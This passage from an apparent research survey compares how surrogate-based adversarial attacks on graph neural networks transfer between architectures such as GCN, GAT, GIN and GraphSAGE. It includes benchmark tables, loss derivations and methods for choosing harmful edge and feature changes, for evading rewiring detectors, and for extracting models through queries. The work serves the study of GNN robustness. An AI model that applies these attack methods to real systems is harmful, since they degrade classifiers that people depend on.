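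The attacker chooses the loss, and GraD showed how much a better choice can improve an attack. But the loss part doesn't transfer perfectly, because its value depends on how confident the model is about each node, and the victim may be confident about different nodes. The architecture part is the bigger problem, since the victim's designer chose the architecture and the attacker may not know what it is.

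Normalisation is one source of difference. A GCN scales down messages from neighbours with many links, while a plain mean ignores the sender's link count. GIN sums messages without dividing, so a new edge doesn't shrink the existing neighbours' contributions.

How the victim treats a node's own features also affects how much of an attack survives. A GCN puts them into the same weighted sum as the neighbours' features, so every added edge dilutes them. GraphSAGE keeps the node's own features separate and gives them their own weights, so an attacker can swamp the neighbours' part of the input but cannot shrink the node's own part. APPNP offers some of the same protection by mixing the node's original prediction back in at every step.

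In a GAT, the weight of a new edge depends on a learned attention score that is not part of a GCN's gradient. Suppose a GAT gives a node and its three neighbours equal scores of 0, so that each has a quarter of the weight. A new neighbour would take 3% of the total with a score of −2, 20% with a score of 0, and 65% with a score of 2. A GAT may therefore almost ignore an edge that a GCN surrogate ranks first, or may amplify its effect.

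A max aggregator is the extreme case, since adding a neighbour may not change its output at all, as in the four-node example.

### An example where the best edge changes

Differences like these can reverse an attacker's ranking of two edges. Suppose a node has three neighbours and the attacker wants to lower its value by adding one edge. The attacker could link it to an isolated node with a feature of −1, which would then have a link count of 2 (the new edge and its link to itself), or to a hub with a feature of −3 and a link count of 50. The new edge brings the target's link count to 5, so under GCN weighting the isolated node contributes $-1/\sqrt{5 \times 2}$ and the hub contributes $-3/\sqrt{5 \times 50}$.

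| Rule for combining neighbours | Isolated node | Hub |
|---|---|---|
| GCN weighting | −0.316 | −0.190 |
| Mean of the neighbours | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Sum, as in GIN | −1 | −3 |
| Maximum, if an existing neighbour is above −1 | no effect | no effect |

The existing neighbours' contributions also change under some of these rules, but by the same amount whichever candidate the attacker picks. A GCN surrogate would choose the isolated node, as it would whenever the hub had more than 18 links. Against a victim that averages, the isolated node has a third of the effect the hub would have had.

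The edge still pushes the victim in the intended direction. Both candidates lower the target's value under the GCN, the mean and the sum, and only the size of the drop differs. If real architectures mostly differ in this way, an attack should usually be weaker on a new victim but still have some effect.

### From a GCN surrogate to a GAT victim

Peng and Xu found roughly this. They used a two-layer GCN surrogate to change 5% of the edges in four graphs, then trained GCN and GAT victims from scratch on the altered graphs, ten times each. On the clean graphs, the two victims' accuracies were within two points of each other. Each cell below gives the drop in accuracy from the clean graph, in points, for the GCN and then the GAT. Metacon-D is one version of the attack by Yoon and colleagues. MetaDist is Peng and Xu's own method, which keeps updating its surrogate's guidance as the graph changes.

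| Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 1.0 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 1.4 | 0.5 / 1.3 | 3.5 / 2.2 |
| Meta-Self | 7.5 / 3.7 | 5.0 / 3.3 | 3.8 / 0.2 | 17.7 / 7.2 |
| AtkSE | 5.6 / 0.7 | 10.2 / 8.7 | 7.0 / 0.7 | 19.3 / 9.4 |
| GraD | 13.3 / 4.7 | 5.7 / 3.1 | 11.7 / 1.6 | 20.8 / 10.0 |
| Metacon-D | 5.9 / 4.7 | 6.8 / 4.6 | 6.8 / 5.4 | 18.8 / 10.6 |
| MetaDist | 15.5 / 5.8 | 11.9 / 8.7 | 14.6 / 6.7 | 27.2 / 19.8 |

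All five surrogate attacks harmed the GAT less than the GCN on all four datasets, and in 11 of the 20 comparisons the GAT lost less than half as much accuracy. On Citeseer, Meta-Self and AtkSE harmed the GAT less than random edits did. Differences of about a point are close to the variation between training runs, but an attack that needs this much computation should clearly beat random edits.

Random edits harmed the GAT slightly more than the GCN on three of the four networks, which is some evidence that GATs are not simply tougher. But the effects of these edits are small, and a GAT could still be good at resisting strong attacks. Peng and Xu did not attack the GAT through a GAT surrogate, so their results don't show how much damage a well-matched attack could do.

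An attack's strength against the surrogate's own architecture is a poor predictor of its strength against other architectures. On Cora, GraD lowered the GCN's accuracy by more than twice as much as Metacon-D did, but both lowered the GAT's by 4.7 points. Metacon-D kept between 56% and 81% of its effect on every network, while GraD kept between 14% and 54%. Metacon-D's edits may depend less on how the surrogate trains, but no experiment isolates the reason.

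MetaDist did the most damage to the GAT on every network, although its lead over AtkSE on Cora-ML was only 0.04 points. Peng and Xu take this as a sign that MetaDist finds weaknesses intrinsic to message passing. But it lost more than half of its effect on Cora and Citeseer, and much of its advantage against the GAT probably comes from having been a much stronger attack to begin with.

### Separating a tough victim from a poor match

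To tell whether an attack failed because the victim is robust or because the surrogate is a poor match, one has to attack the same victim both directly and through a surrogate. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2022) did this for models that classify whole molecules in *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*. Their strongest attack, CAMA-subgraph, ranks a molecule's atoms by how much they contribute to the predicted class, keeps the top half, and learns which edges to flip among them. It could change 10% of each graph's edges after the victim was trained. They ran it once with full access to each victim and once on a GCN surrogate.

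The victims were a GIN and two less common designs, IGNN and g-U-Nets. IGNN passes messages repeatedly until the node vectors stop changing, and g-U-Nets shrink the graph in stages by dropping nodes. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on two molecular datasets.

| Victim | COX2, full access | COX2, GCN surrogate | NCI1, full access | NCI1, GCN surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
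| GIN | 58.4 | 53.7 | 54.4 | 25.8 |
| IGNN | 34.9 | 12.2 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| g-U-Nets | 33.8 | 11.6 | 23.8 | 7.5 |

Most of the apparent robustness of IGNN and g-U-Nets, which look fairly robust in the surrogate columns, came from the architecture mismatch, since the same method did about three times as much damage to both with full access. For the GIN, the effect of the mismatch depended on the dataset. It gave almost no protection on COX2, while on NCI1 the GIN lost about half as much accuracy as it did under full access.

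GradArgmax, a simpler attack that flips the edges with the largest gradients, lost more of its effect than CAMA-subgraph when it used the GCN surrogate. On MUTAG, a third set of molecules, GradArgmax lowered a GIN's accuracy by 43.3 points with full access and by 12.8 points through the surrogate. CAMA-subgraph lowered the same victim's accuracy by 74.4 points with full access and by 59.5 through the surrogate.

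### Four kinds of victim in one benchmark

The most extensive evidence comes from the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, who trained 453,461 models. They used about 354,500 of these to tune the GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE victims. For each victim and each random split of the data, they tried 2,187 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out clean nodes. They used the remaining 99,000 or so models to evaluate the attacks.

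The victims are tuned because one with badly chosen settings can look fragile or robust for reasons unrelated to its architecture. Tuning sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the attacks' success rates, by 5.2 points on average and by up to 19 points. That is as large as some of the differences between architectures reported in other papers.

Five of the six published attacks, including Nettack, FGA, PGD and PR-BCD, used a GCN as the surrogate regardless of the victim's architecture. The sixth, SGA, searches only a small subgraph around its target and used a GCN without the nonlinear steps. Each run targeted 50 nodes that the victim had classified correctly, chosen to include nodes with many and few links and nodes with high and low confidence. The next table shows the percentage of targets on Cora that each attack made the victim misclassify by changing two edges per target after training.

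| Attack | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | PNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 49.6 | 45.2 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| PR-BCD | 53.9 | 40.5 | 35.5 | 43.1 |
| FGA | 46.1 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 40.4 |
| PGD | 48.0 | 36.3 | 33.5 | 40.3 |
| SGA | 44.7 | 34.7 | 33.5 | 40.3 |

These figures varied by 4 to 11 points between runs, so small gaps mean little, but PR-BCD's reversal is consistent across the benchmark. Against a GCN, it beat Nettack on Cora and Citeseer at every budget from one edge to five. Averaged over three citation networks and all five budgets, its rank among seven attacks (1 is best) was 2.5 against the GCN, but worsened to 3.7 against GIN, 3.9 against GraphSAGE and 4.6 against PNA. Nettack's average ranks against the same victims, in the same order, were 2.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.5. With five edges per target on Cora, Nettack fooled each of the four victims on 64% to 69% of the targets.

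Nettack and PR-BCD both used a GCN surrogate, so the surrogate's architecture alone cannot explain why Nettack transferred and PR-BCD did not. The difference may come from how they use the surrogate. Nettack scores whole edge flips one at a time, while PR-BCD optimizes many fractional edges together and may partly fit them to details that another model lacks. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

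Nettack isn't reliable on every graph, either. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes, Nettack fooled the GCN on 3% of targets with a single edge, compared with 58% for PR-BCD. PR-BCD averaged 35% over the GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE victims, which implies an average of only about 24% on the last two, so the drop between architectures also appears on this very different graph.

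### Retraining narrows the gap

In these tests, attacks transferred better to other architectures when the victim trained on the altered graph (poisoning) than when it did not (evasion). On Cora, again with two edges per target, FGA's success rate was 15 points lower against GIN than against the GCN under evasion, but 4 points lower under poisoning. PR-BCD's gap shrank from 13 points to 3, and Nettack did slightly better against GIN than against the GCN under poisoning. On Chameleon, the same calculation as before gives PR-BCD about 41% against GIN and GraphSAGE under poisoning, compared with 24% under evasion.

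Bad edges in the training data probably harm many kinds of model because every victim learns from the same corrupted neighbourhoods. But part of the difference may be an artefact. The researchers chose targets that one trained victim had classified correctly, and a fifth of these were its least confident correct predictions. A retrained victim could misclassify some of them even on a clean graph, and the benchmark would count those errors as successful attacks. If GIN's predictions vary more between training runs than the GCN's do, this would make poisoning attacks on GIN look more effective than they are. Retraining each victim on the clean graph and counting its errors on the same targets would measure the size of this effect.

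Nor does retraining guarantee good transfer. Peng and Xu's GAT trained on the poisoned graph and still escaped most of the damage on Citeseer.

### GraphSAGE is sometimes the easier victim

On the three citation networks, GraphSAGE was the most robust of the four victims. Nettack fooled it on 44.8% of targets on average in the evasion tests, compared with 48.5% for GIN, the next lowest. But on OGB-arXiv, a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers, GraphSAGE was less robust than the GCN at every budget. With five edges per target, SGA fooled GraphSAGE on 71.3% of targets and the GCN on 58.7%. Under poisoning, the gap grew to 16 points.

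PR-BCD did the opposite on the same network, with 39.3% against the GCN and 28.0% against GraphSAGE. SGA also did less harm to GraphSAGE than to the GCN on Cora, so neither the attack nor the graph alone explains the exception. The benchmark used only one split of OGB-arXiv because of the computation required, and the two victims had different targets because each victim had to classify its own target nodes correctly. Still, these results show that attacks made on a GCN are not always less effective against GraphSAGE.

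Models with the same architecture name can also use different aggregators. Ngo and colleagues tuned the aggregator along with other settings, so their GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE victims could each use a sum, a mean or a maximum. The benchmark shows how well attacks transfer to well-tuned models of each family, but not which aggregator was responsible for the results.

### An earlier study with a different ranking

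Wu, Cui and colleagues had already varied both the surrogate and the victim in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024). They ran Metattack on several architectures, changing 5% of the edges, and tested each altered graph on the others. Attacks made on a GAT transferred best, and those made on other architectures generally transferred weakly. GAT and APPNP were the hardest to harm with attacks made on another architecture, which fits Peng and Xu's results, while the GCN was easy to harm. Since the GCN is also the standard test victim, published success rates probably overstate how well the same attacks would work on other models.

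Depth affected how well attacks transferred even within one architecture. Attacks made on a two-layer GCN harmed a four-layer GCN more than attacks made on the four-layer model harmed the two-layer one. An attacker who correctly guesses that the victim is a GCN can still have a surrogate of the wrong depth.

Wu and colleagues also describe GraphSAGE as highly vulnerable, while Ngo and colleagues found it the most resilient. Much of this disagreement comes from what they measured. When Metattack changed 10% of Cora's edges, GraphSAGE fell from 66.2% to 60.3% accuracy and APPNP from 76.2% to 66.0%. Wu and colleagues count APPNP as more robust because its final accuracy was higher, although GraphSAGE lost less. They also trained every model for the same 200 rounds with similar settings. On one network of products, their GIN reached only 30% accuracy before any attack, so its results under attack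 are hard to interpret. Ngo and colleagues' later benchmark is a better basis for comparing architectures because its victims were tuned.

### When the attacker changes features instead of edges

For attacks on node features, there is now a theory of when transfer should work. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, start from a GCN with $L$ layers and remove its nonlinear steps. Changing the features by $\Delta X$ then changes the class scores by

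$$\hat{A}^L \, \Delta X \, W,$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and $W$ is the product of all the layers' weight matrices. The attacker wants to make this change as large as possible, measured by its largest singular value, while keeping the sum of the squared feature changes within a budget $\gamma$. The best solution is

$$\Delta X^* = \sqrt{\gamma}\; s\, w_1^{\top}, \qquad s = \frac{\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}}{\|\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}\|}.$$

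The vector $s$ has one entry per node, proportional to the square root of the node's number of links, so it depends only on the graph. The vector $w_1$, which depends only on the weights, is the combination of features that $W$ amplifies most.

The two parts separate because the graph and the weights act on different sides of $\Delta X$. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ never enlarges a pattern of values across the nodes, and it leaves the pattern $s$ unchanged, however many layers there are. Multiplying by $W$ enlarges $w_1$ more than any other direction, so no perturbation within the same budget can do better than one that combines $s$ and $w_1$. In the four-node row from earlier, where the link counts are 2, 3, 3 and 2, the attacker would put 30% of the squared budget on each middle node and 20% on each end node.

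The resulting attack, SepAttack, needs no gradients, but it needs a trained model's weights to find $w_1$, so an attacker without the victim's weights still has to train a surrogate. The graph part $s$ is the same for every victim, so Mafi and colleagues predict that the attack will transfer to the extent that the victim shares $w_1$. Sharing first-layer weights would not be enough, because $w_1$ depends on the product of all the layers' weights. The theorem also uses the GCN's normalisation, so the same perturbation is not guaranteed to be the worst one for a victim that averages its neighbours differently.

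Mafi and colleagues ran SepAttack against a GCN, then tested the same attack on GAT, GraphSAGE, APPNP and JKNet, which combines the outputs of all its layers. On Cora-ML and PubMed, whose features are continuous numbers, these other victims lost 97% to 104% as much accuracy as the GCN did. They lost only 21% to 69% as much on Cora and Citeseer, whose features are zeros and ones. The researchers attribute the weaker transfer to the architectures learning different versions of $w_1$ on those two datasets.

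On the networks with continuous features, PGD and a one-step gradient attack, both applied to features, transferred almost perfectly, as SepAttack did, and PGD damaged the GCN more than SepAttack did. The perturbations were large, lowering the GCN's accuracy by 44 to 76 points, so the results are weak evidence about subtle changes. They are also weak evidence for a general rule about continuous and binary features, because only two networks of each kind were tested.

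Wang and colleagues' molecule data happen to fit the same pattern. Their feature attack through a GCN surrogate kept 56% to 133% of its full-access effect on the two datasets whose features include numerical attributes, and 35% to 68% on the two whose features record only the type of atom. On COX2, the mismatch protected IGNN and g-U-Nets much less against feature changes, which kept about 80% of their effect, than against edge changes, which kept about 35%.

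Feature attacks plausibly transfer better than edge attacks because they leave the edges alone, and every GNN spreads the altered values to neighbours in some form. An edge attack changes how values spread, which is where the architectures differ. The separation argument does not hold for edge attacks because they change $\hat{A}$ itself, and Mafi and colleagues leave that case open.

### Training against the separated attack

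Mafi and colleagues also use the formula for defence, in a form of adversarial training called SepAT. Adversarial training normally searches for the worst perturbation at every step, which multiplies the computation. SepAT takes the perturbation from the formula instead. At each step it recomputes $w_1$, runs the model with $\Delta X^*$ added to the features and again with it subtracted, and penalises any change in the outputs on the labelled nodes. It uses both signs because the nonlinear steps in a real GCN make the model respond differently to each. Shrinking the weights wouldn't work, since that would reduce the margins between the correct class and the others by the same proportion as the attack's effect.

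| Network | Clean, ordinary GCN | Clean, SepAT | Attacked, ordinary GCN | Attacked, SepAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7% | 82.2% | 16.0% | 41.3% |
| Citeseer | 69.9% | 68.2% | 15.4% | 33.2% |
| PubMed | 78.1% | 75.9% | 40.6% | 42.6% |

On Cora, the defence raises accuracy under attack by 25 points, to a still poor 41%, and lowers clean accuracy by half a point. On PubMed, it lowers clean accuracy by about as much as it raises accuracy under attack. PubMed is also the only one of the three networks where the attack transfers almost perfectly, so the defence helps least where an attacker with a mismatched surrogate has the best chance. Mafi and colleagues tested the defence only against SepAttack, not against an attacker who knew about the defence and could try other directions.

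### When to expect poor transfer

An attack that uses a GCN's gradients to choose which edges to change will probably lose much of its effect on a victim that weighs its neighbours by a different rule. This happened in most of the comparisons on citation networks and molecules, often with a loss of half or more. The loss is usually smaller for Nettack on citation networks and for changes to continuous features, and it may be smaller when the victim trains on the altered graph. AtkSE's results on Cora-ML and SGA's on OGB-arXiv show that a gradient attack on edges can also work as well or better on the new victim, but nobody has a theory that predicts when.

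## Can an attacker close the gap without querying the victim?

Published evidence suggests that an attacker can only partly close the gap without querying the victim. The attacker can train a surrogate whose gradients depend less on its own quirks, or rank nodes by a score computed from the graph alone. Both methods have produced stronger attacks, but researchers have tested them on few architectures, and part of the gain tends to disappear when the victim differs from the surrogate.

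### SRLIM: a surrogate that preserves distances

A classifier needs to place each node near others of its class, but it can do this without preserving the distances between nodes in the original graph. Suppose a node is closest to class B in the graph, but the surrogate places it beside class C. The surrogate's gradient then points towards edges that push the node towards C, because that looks like the easiest mistake to cause. A victim that arranges the classes differently may not make that mistake.

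Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks*, blame poor transfer partly on this distortion. Their remedy, SRLIM, adds a second goal to the surrogate's training. It measures the distance between two nodes along the shortest path between them, with each edge's length based on the features at its two ends, and converts the distance into a similarity $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. It then repeats the calculation with the surrogate's hidden vectors in place of the features, which gives $t_{ij}$. The surrogate minimizes

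$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j}\left[s_{ij}\log\frac{s_{ij}}{t_{ij}} + (1-s_{ij})\log\frac{1-s_{ij}}{1-t_{ij}}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is the usual cross-entropy and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new goal. For a pair with a similarity of 0.9 in the graph, the penalty is 0 if the surrogate also gives 0.9, 0.37 if it gives 0.5, and 1.76 if it gives 0.1. To save computation, SRLIM compares only pairs within random batches of nodes.

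SRLIM changes only the surrogate. It chooses edges the same way as EpoAtk, a relative of Metattack that evaluates several candidate flips instead of just taking the one with the largest gradient. Comparing SRLIM with EpoAtk therefore isolates the effect of preserving distances. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the victim's error rate by changing 5% of the edges. All the surrogates were GCNs, and ChebNet is the older design that the GCN simplifies.

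| Attack | Cora, GCN / ChebNet | Cora-ML, GCN / ChebNet | Citeseer, GCN / ChebNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Self | 7.9 / 3.7 | 4.2 / 3.0 | 6.3 / 1.5 |
| EpoAtk | 10.7 / 3.4 | 10.7 / 1.3 | 7.2 / 1.8 |
| SRLIM | 11.9 / 4.5 | 11.7 / 1.4 | 7.9 / 2.4 |

Averaged over the three networks and budgets of 1%, 3% and 5%, SRLIM outperformed EpoAtk by 1.0 point against the GCN and 0.4 points against ChebNet. If preserving distances mainly helped attacks transfer between architectures, the gain should have been larger against ChebNet. In three of the nine comparisons, SRLIM harmed ChebNet less than Meta-Self did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the procedure borrowed from EpoAtk.

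SRLIM may instead help by making the surrogate depend less on its random starting weights. In plots of the hidden vectors, two ordinary GCNs with different starting weights arranged the same nodes differently, while two SRLIM surrogates arranged them much more alike. More stable surrogates should give more stable gradients, which AtkSE also aimed for. That would help even when the attacker had guessed the architecture correctly.

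### MetaDist: a teacher that changes with the graph

MetaDist, the attack by Peng and Xu that did the most harm in the GCN-to-GAT tests, changes the errors that the attacker tries to cause in the surrogate. Metattack's pseudo-labels record only the class that the surrogate rates most likely, so a node with a 51% probability of being in a class gets the same label as a node with 99%. The labels also stay fixed while the attacker changes hundreds of edges.

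MetaDist uses two GCN surrogates, called the teacher and the student. The teacher first trains on the clean graph. It provides soft labels, meaning its probabilities for all the classes. Each round of the attack then has four steps:

1. Train the student on the current, altered graph.
2. Move the teacher's weights one small step, using the student's final training gradient.
3. Run both models on the current graph and measure how much their predictions for the unlabelled nodes diverge.
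4. Flip the edge whose meta-gradient predicts the largest rise in that divergence.

The teacher gets only a small update because full retraining on the altered graph would make it identical to the student, leaving no divergence to increase. Without any update, the teacher's weights would fit the graph less and less as the attack went on.

The choice of divergence matters more than the choice of teacher. Let $p_c$ and $q_c$ be the teacher's and the student's probabilities for class $c$ at one node. The ordinary Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is $\sum_c p_c \log(p_c/q_c)$, and MetaDist uses the reverse, $\sum_c q_c \log(q_c/p_c)$. Reverse KL needs soft labels because a teacher probability of zero would make it infinite.

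As with GraD's loss, the difference lies in how much each node contributes to the gradient. With two classes, let $p$ and $q$ be the two models' probabilities for the teacher's preferred class. A node's weight under ordinary KL is $2|p-q|$. Under reverse KL it is

$$2q(1-q)\left|\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right|,$$

which is GraD's weight multiplied by the gap between the two models' log-odds. The table gives the weights for a teacher that is 95% confident.

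| Student's probability $q$ | Ordinary KL | GraD's loss | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.88 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.32 | 1.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.47 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 1.22 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

Ordinary KL, like cross-entropy, gives the most weight to nodes that are already misclassified with high confidence. Reverse KL gives these nodes little weight. Its weight peaks at about $q = 0.36$, just after a node changes class, so the attack keeps pushing nodes that are only narrowly misclassified. This fits the confidence of the errors on Cora and Polblogs. Most nodes misclassified under GraD had 40–70% confidence in the wrong class, while most under MetaDist had close to 100%.

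Peng and Xu also attribute reverse KL's advantage to its larger gradients, which were more than ten times the size of GraD's in one test on Cora. But size alone cannot explain the advantage, because the attacker flips whichever edge ranks first, and multiplying every gradient by ten doesn't change the ranking.

The ablation replaces or removes one part of MetaDist at a time. The figures are a GCN victim's accuracy after the attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

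| Version | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MetaDist | 67.2% | 73.8% | 57.6% | 68.1% |
| Ordinary KL | 75.0% | 78.6% | 67.4% | 75.0% |
| Fixed teacher labels | 68.4% | 76.3% | 61.5% | 72.4% |
| New labels each round, but fixed teacher weights | 69.8% | 76.1% | 59.0% | 71.2% |

Switching to ordinary KL weakened the attack by 5 to 10 points. That version was only 0.3 to 2.6 points stronger than Meta-Self, so soft labels and an adapting teacher add little without the right loss function. Keeping the teacher's labels fixed weakened the attack by 1 to 4 points, though the drop on Cora is within the variation between runs.

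Peng and Xu argue that the changing teacher also improves transfer. An attack that has to work against a sequence of slightly different teachers should be less likely to exploit the quirks of one model, and they use this to support their claim that MetaDist finds weaknesses intrinsic to message passing. The ablation cannot test whether transfer to other architectures improves, because its only victim is a GCN, like the surrogate. The teachers also differ only in their weights, so they all combine neighbours by the same rule.

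The evidence from other victims is thin for a claim about message passing in general. The GAT is the only undefended victim with a different architecture. Peng and Xu also attacked three defended models, RGCN, ProGNN and SimPGCN, on two networks. MetaDist beat the other gradient attacks every time, lowering ProGNN's accuracy by 6.3 points on Cora and 10.0 on Polblogs. But all three defences build on graph convolution. The general claim would need tests on victims such as GIN, PNA and GraphSAGE, for which MetaDist has no published results.

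### Ranking nodes by random walks

Another approach estimates part of the gradient from the graph alone. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) considers an attacker who sees neither the victim's parameters nor its predictions. The attacker may alter the features of only 1% of the nodes and may not alter the best-connected ones, much as a spammer cannot take over celebrity accounts. Every chosen node gets the same small change $\epsilon$ to its features, so the attacker only has to decide which nodes to choose.

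With the victim's gradient, the attacker could estimate the effect of altering node $i$ as

$$\sum_j \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_j}{\partial z_j}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial X_i}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the loss at node $j$ and $z_j$ holds that node's class scores. Ma and colleagues remove the model from this formula with two assumptions. One concerns a GCN that averages its neighbours: if every path through its nonlinear steps is active with the same probability, the expected value of $\partial z_j/\partial X_i$ is a fixed matrix times $[M^L]_{ji}$. Here $M$ describes a random walk in which a walker moves to a random neighbour or stays put, with equal chances, and $[M^L]_{ji}$ is the probability of going from $j$ to $i$ in $L$ steps. The other assumption is that labels and errors follow the same distribution at every node, which makes the expected loss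 term the same everywhere.

The expected effect of altering node $i$ is then a constant times

$$I_i = \sum_j [M^L]_{ji}.$$

If one walker starts at every node, $I_i$ is the expected number of walkers that end at $i$. In the four-node row from earlier, after two steps, each end node scores 0.81 and each middle node 1.19. The attacker can rank the nodes without knowing the constant, as long as $\epsilon$ points in a harmful direction.

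The score predicted the loss well but not the accuracy. On Citeseer, the GCN's loss rose almost in proportion to the size of the feature change, while its accuracy soon stopped falling. The highest-scoring nodes tend to influence the same neighbours, so the attacker keeps using its budget on nodes the victim already misclassifies.

Ma and colleagues therefore add a greedy correction. For each node, the attacker lists the 30 nodes where four-step walks from it most often end. The attacker then picks the node that appears on the most lists, removes those lists, excludes the chosen node's direct neighbours and repeats. The table shows the accuracy after attacks that could not alter the 10% of nodes with the most connections. The GCN had two layers and JKNet had seven.

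| Nodes chosen by | Cora, GCN | Cora, JKNet | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, JKNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6% | 86.2% | 75.1% | 72.9% |
| Chance | 81.3% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 60.8% |
| Number of links | 78.2% | 60.7% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Random-walk score | 79.5% | 71.2% | 69.9% | 60.8% |
| Corrected score | 78.5% | 52.7% | 65.1% | 46.6% |

The uncorrected random-walk score did worse than counting links in all 18 of the study's comparisons, and on Cora it harmed JKNet less than random choices did. The corrected score beat link counts in 16 of the 18, so most of the practical benefit comes from spreading out the altered nodes. The corrected attack used four-step walks against both victims, which suggests that the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's depth.

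The method still depends on the model in one way that the formula doesn't show. To build $\epsilon$, Ma and colleagues averaged the model's gradients over all the nodes, then used the result to choose 2% of the features and the direction in which to change each. They treat this as a stand-in for knowledge of the subject, such as which words suggest that a paper belongs to a certain field. The follow-up study, *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021), takes the feature change from 20 separately trained GCNs and attacks a GCN, a GAT and JKNet. This avoids using the victim's gradients at all, but it requires surrogate models again.

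The random-walk score also applies only to changes in features. It ranks nodes by how their altered values will spread along existing edges and does not estimate the effect of adding an edge.

### Blackknife: rewiring from local information

The 2026 attack *Blackknife* changes edges, and its attacker sees even less of the graph. The attacker knows each target node's true label and edges, and the features of its neighbours and of some candidate new neighbours. The attacker cannot see the rest of the graph or the victim's architecture or outputs.

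Blackknife pools the edges around all the targets and trains one surrogate on them, a relational GCN with separate weights for each type of edge. It then runs PGD on this surrogate to increase the margin of a wrong class over the true one. The attack doesn't query the victim, but it still depends on the surrogate's gradients.

Each change replaces one of the target's edges with another of the same type, so the target keeps the same number of edges of each type. Two further terms make the changes harder to detect. One penalises a new neighbour whose features are less similar to the target's than the removed neighbour's were. The other rewards changes that go undetected by a classifier trained during the attack to recognise rewired neighbourhoods.

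The tests used three heterogeneous graphs, with papers (ACM), films (IMDB) and authors (DBLP) as the targets, and five victim architectures designed for such graphs. The attacks changed edges after training. Each target allowed one to three rewirings, and each competing attack could make the same number of individual edge changes. Blackknife had the highest average success rate in 41 of the 45 settings. With three rewirings per target, it fooled the five victims on these shares of the targets they had originally classified correctly:

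| Graph | HAN | HGT | SimpleHGN | RE-GNN | SeHGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 76% | 84% | 83% | 74% | 76% |
| DBLP | 73% | 69% | 68% | 67% | 73% |
| IMDB | 60% | 63% | 60% | 54% | 70% |

The results differ by at most 16 points between architectures on the same graph, although none of the victims matches the surrogate. This is encouraging for the attacker, but no test used a matching surrogate, so we don't know how much the mismatch reduces the attack's success. A mismatch clearly hurt Blackknife on ACM, where it fooled SeHGNN on 76% of targets, compared with 95% for HGAttack, a rival surrogate attack.

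Some of Blackknife's success also comes from the fact that even random rewiring is effective. Against HGT with three rewirings, Blackknife beat random rewiring by 53 points on ACM, 28 on DBLP and 24 on IMDB, which implies that random rewiring fooled HGT on about 32%, 41% and 39% of targets. On DBLP and IMDB, random rewiring did better than HGAttack. When a target has only a few neighbours, replacing three of them can remove much of the information about it.

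Blackknife needs the true labels of many targets to train its surrogate. In the tests, the attacker had labels for a tenth of all the papers, films or authors. According to the paper, a surrogate limited to local structure also cannot account for defences that use information from farther away to clean up a graph.

### Copying the victim through queries

An attacker who can query the victim can also get a surrogate by training one to reproduce the victim's outputs. Researchers call this model extraction and measure its success by fidelity, the share of test nodes on which the surrogate and the victim agree.

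An architecture mismatch usually lowers fidelity but can also raise it. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GraphIP-Bench*, copied GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE victims into each of the same three architectures. On Cora, the mismatch did little harm, and even the worst mismatched copy agreed with its victim on 83.3% of nodes. The table shows the three other graphs. Computers is a network of products bought together, and in RomanEmpire only 29% of edges join nodes of the same class.

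| Graph and victim | GCN copy | GAT copy | GraphSAGE copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, GCN | 75.8% | 60.5% | 45.9% |
| Computers, GAT | 76.1% | 89.8% | 77.0% |
| Computers, GraphSAGE | 60.7% | 81.2% | 72.9% |
| OGB-arXiv, GCN | 83.1% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| OGB-arXiv, GAT | 44.9% | 80.7% | 90.9% |
| OGB-arXiv, GraphSAGE | 41.9% | 71.4% | 90.3% |
| RomanEmpire, GCN | 63.1% | 74.4% | 82.7% |
| RomanEmpire, GAT | 53.9% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
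| RomanEmpire, GraphSAGE | 38.5% | 47.9% | 92.3% |

On average, copies with a different architecture from the victim's were less faithful than copies with the same one, by 13 points on Computers, 22 on OGB-arXiv and 15 on RomanEmpire. Some of the Computers results varied by more than 25 points between runs. But on RomanEmpire, GraphSAGE made the best copy of every victim, and it copied a GCN victim almost 20 points better than another GCN did. A GCN, the usual surrogate in gray-box attacks, made the worst copy of GraphSAGE on all three graphs. An attacker who can query the victim can detect a poor copy by testing it on answers held back from training, but an attacker without queries has no answers to test it on.

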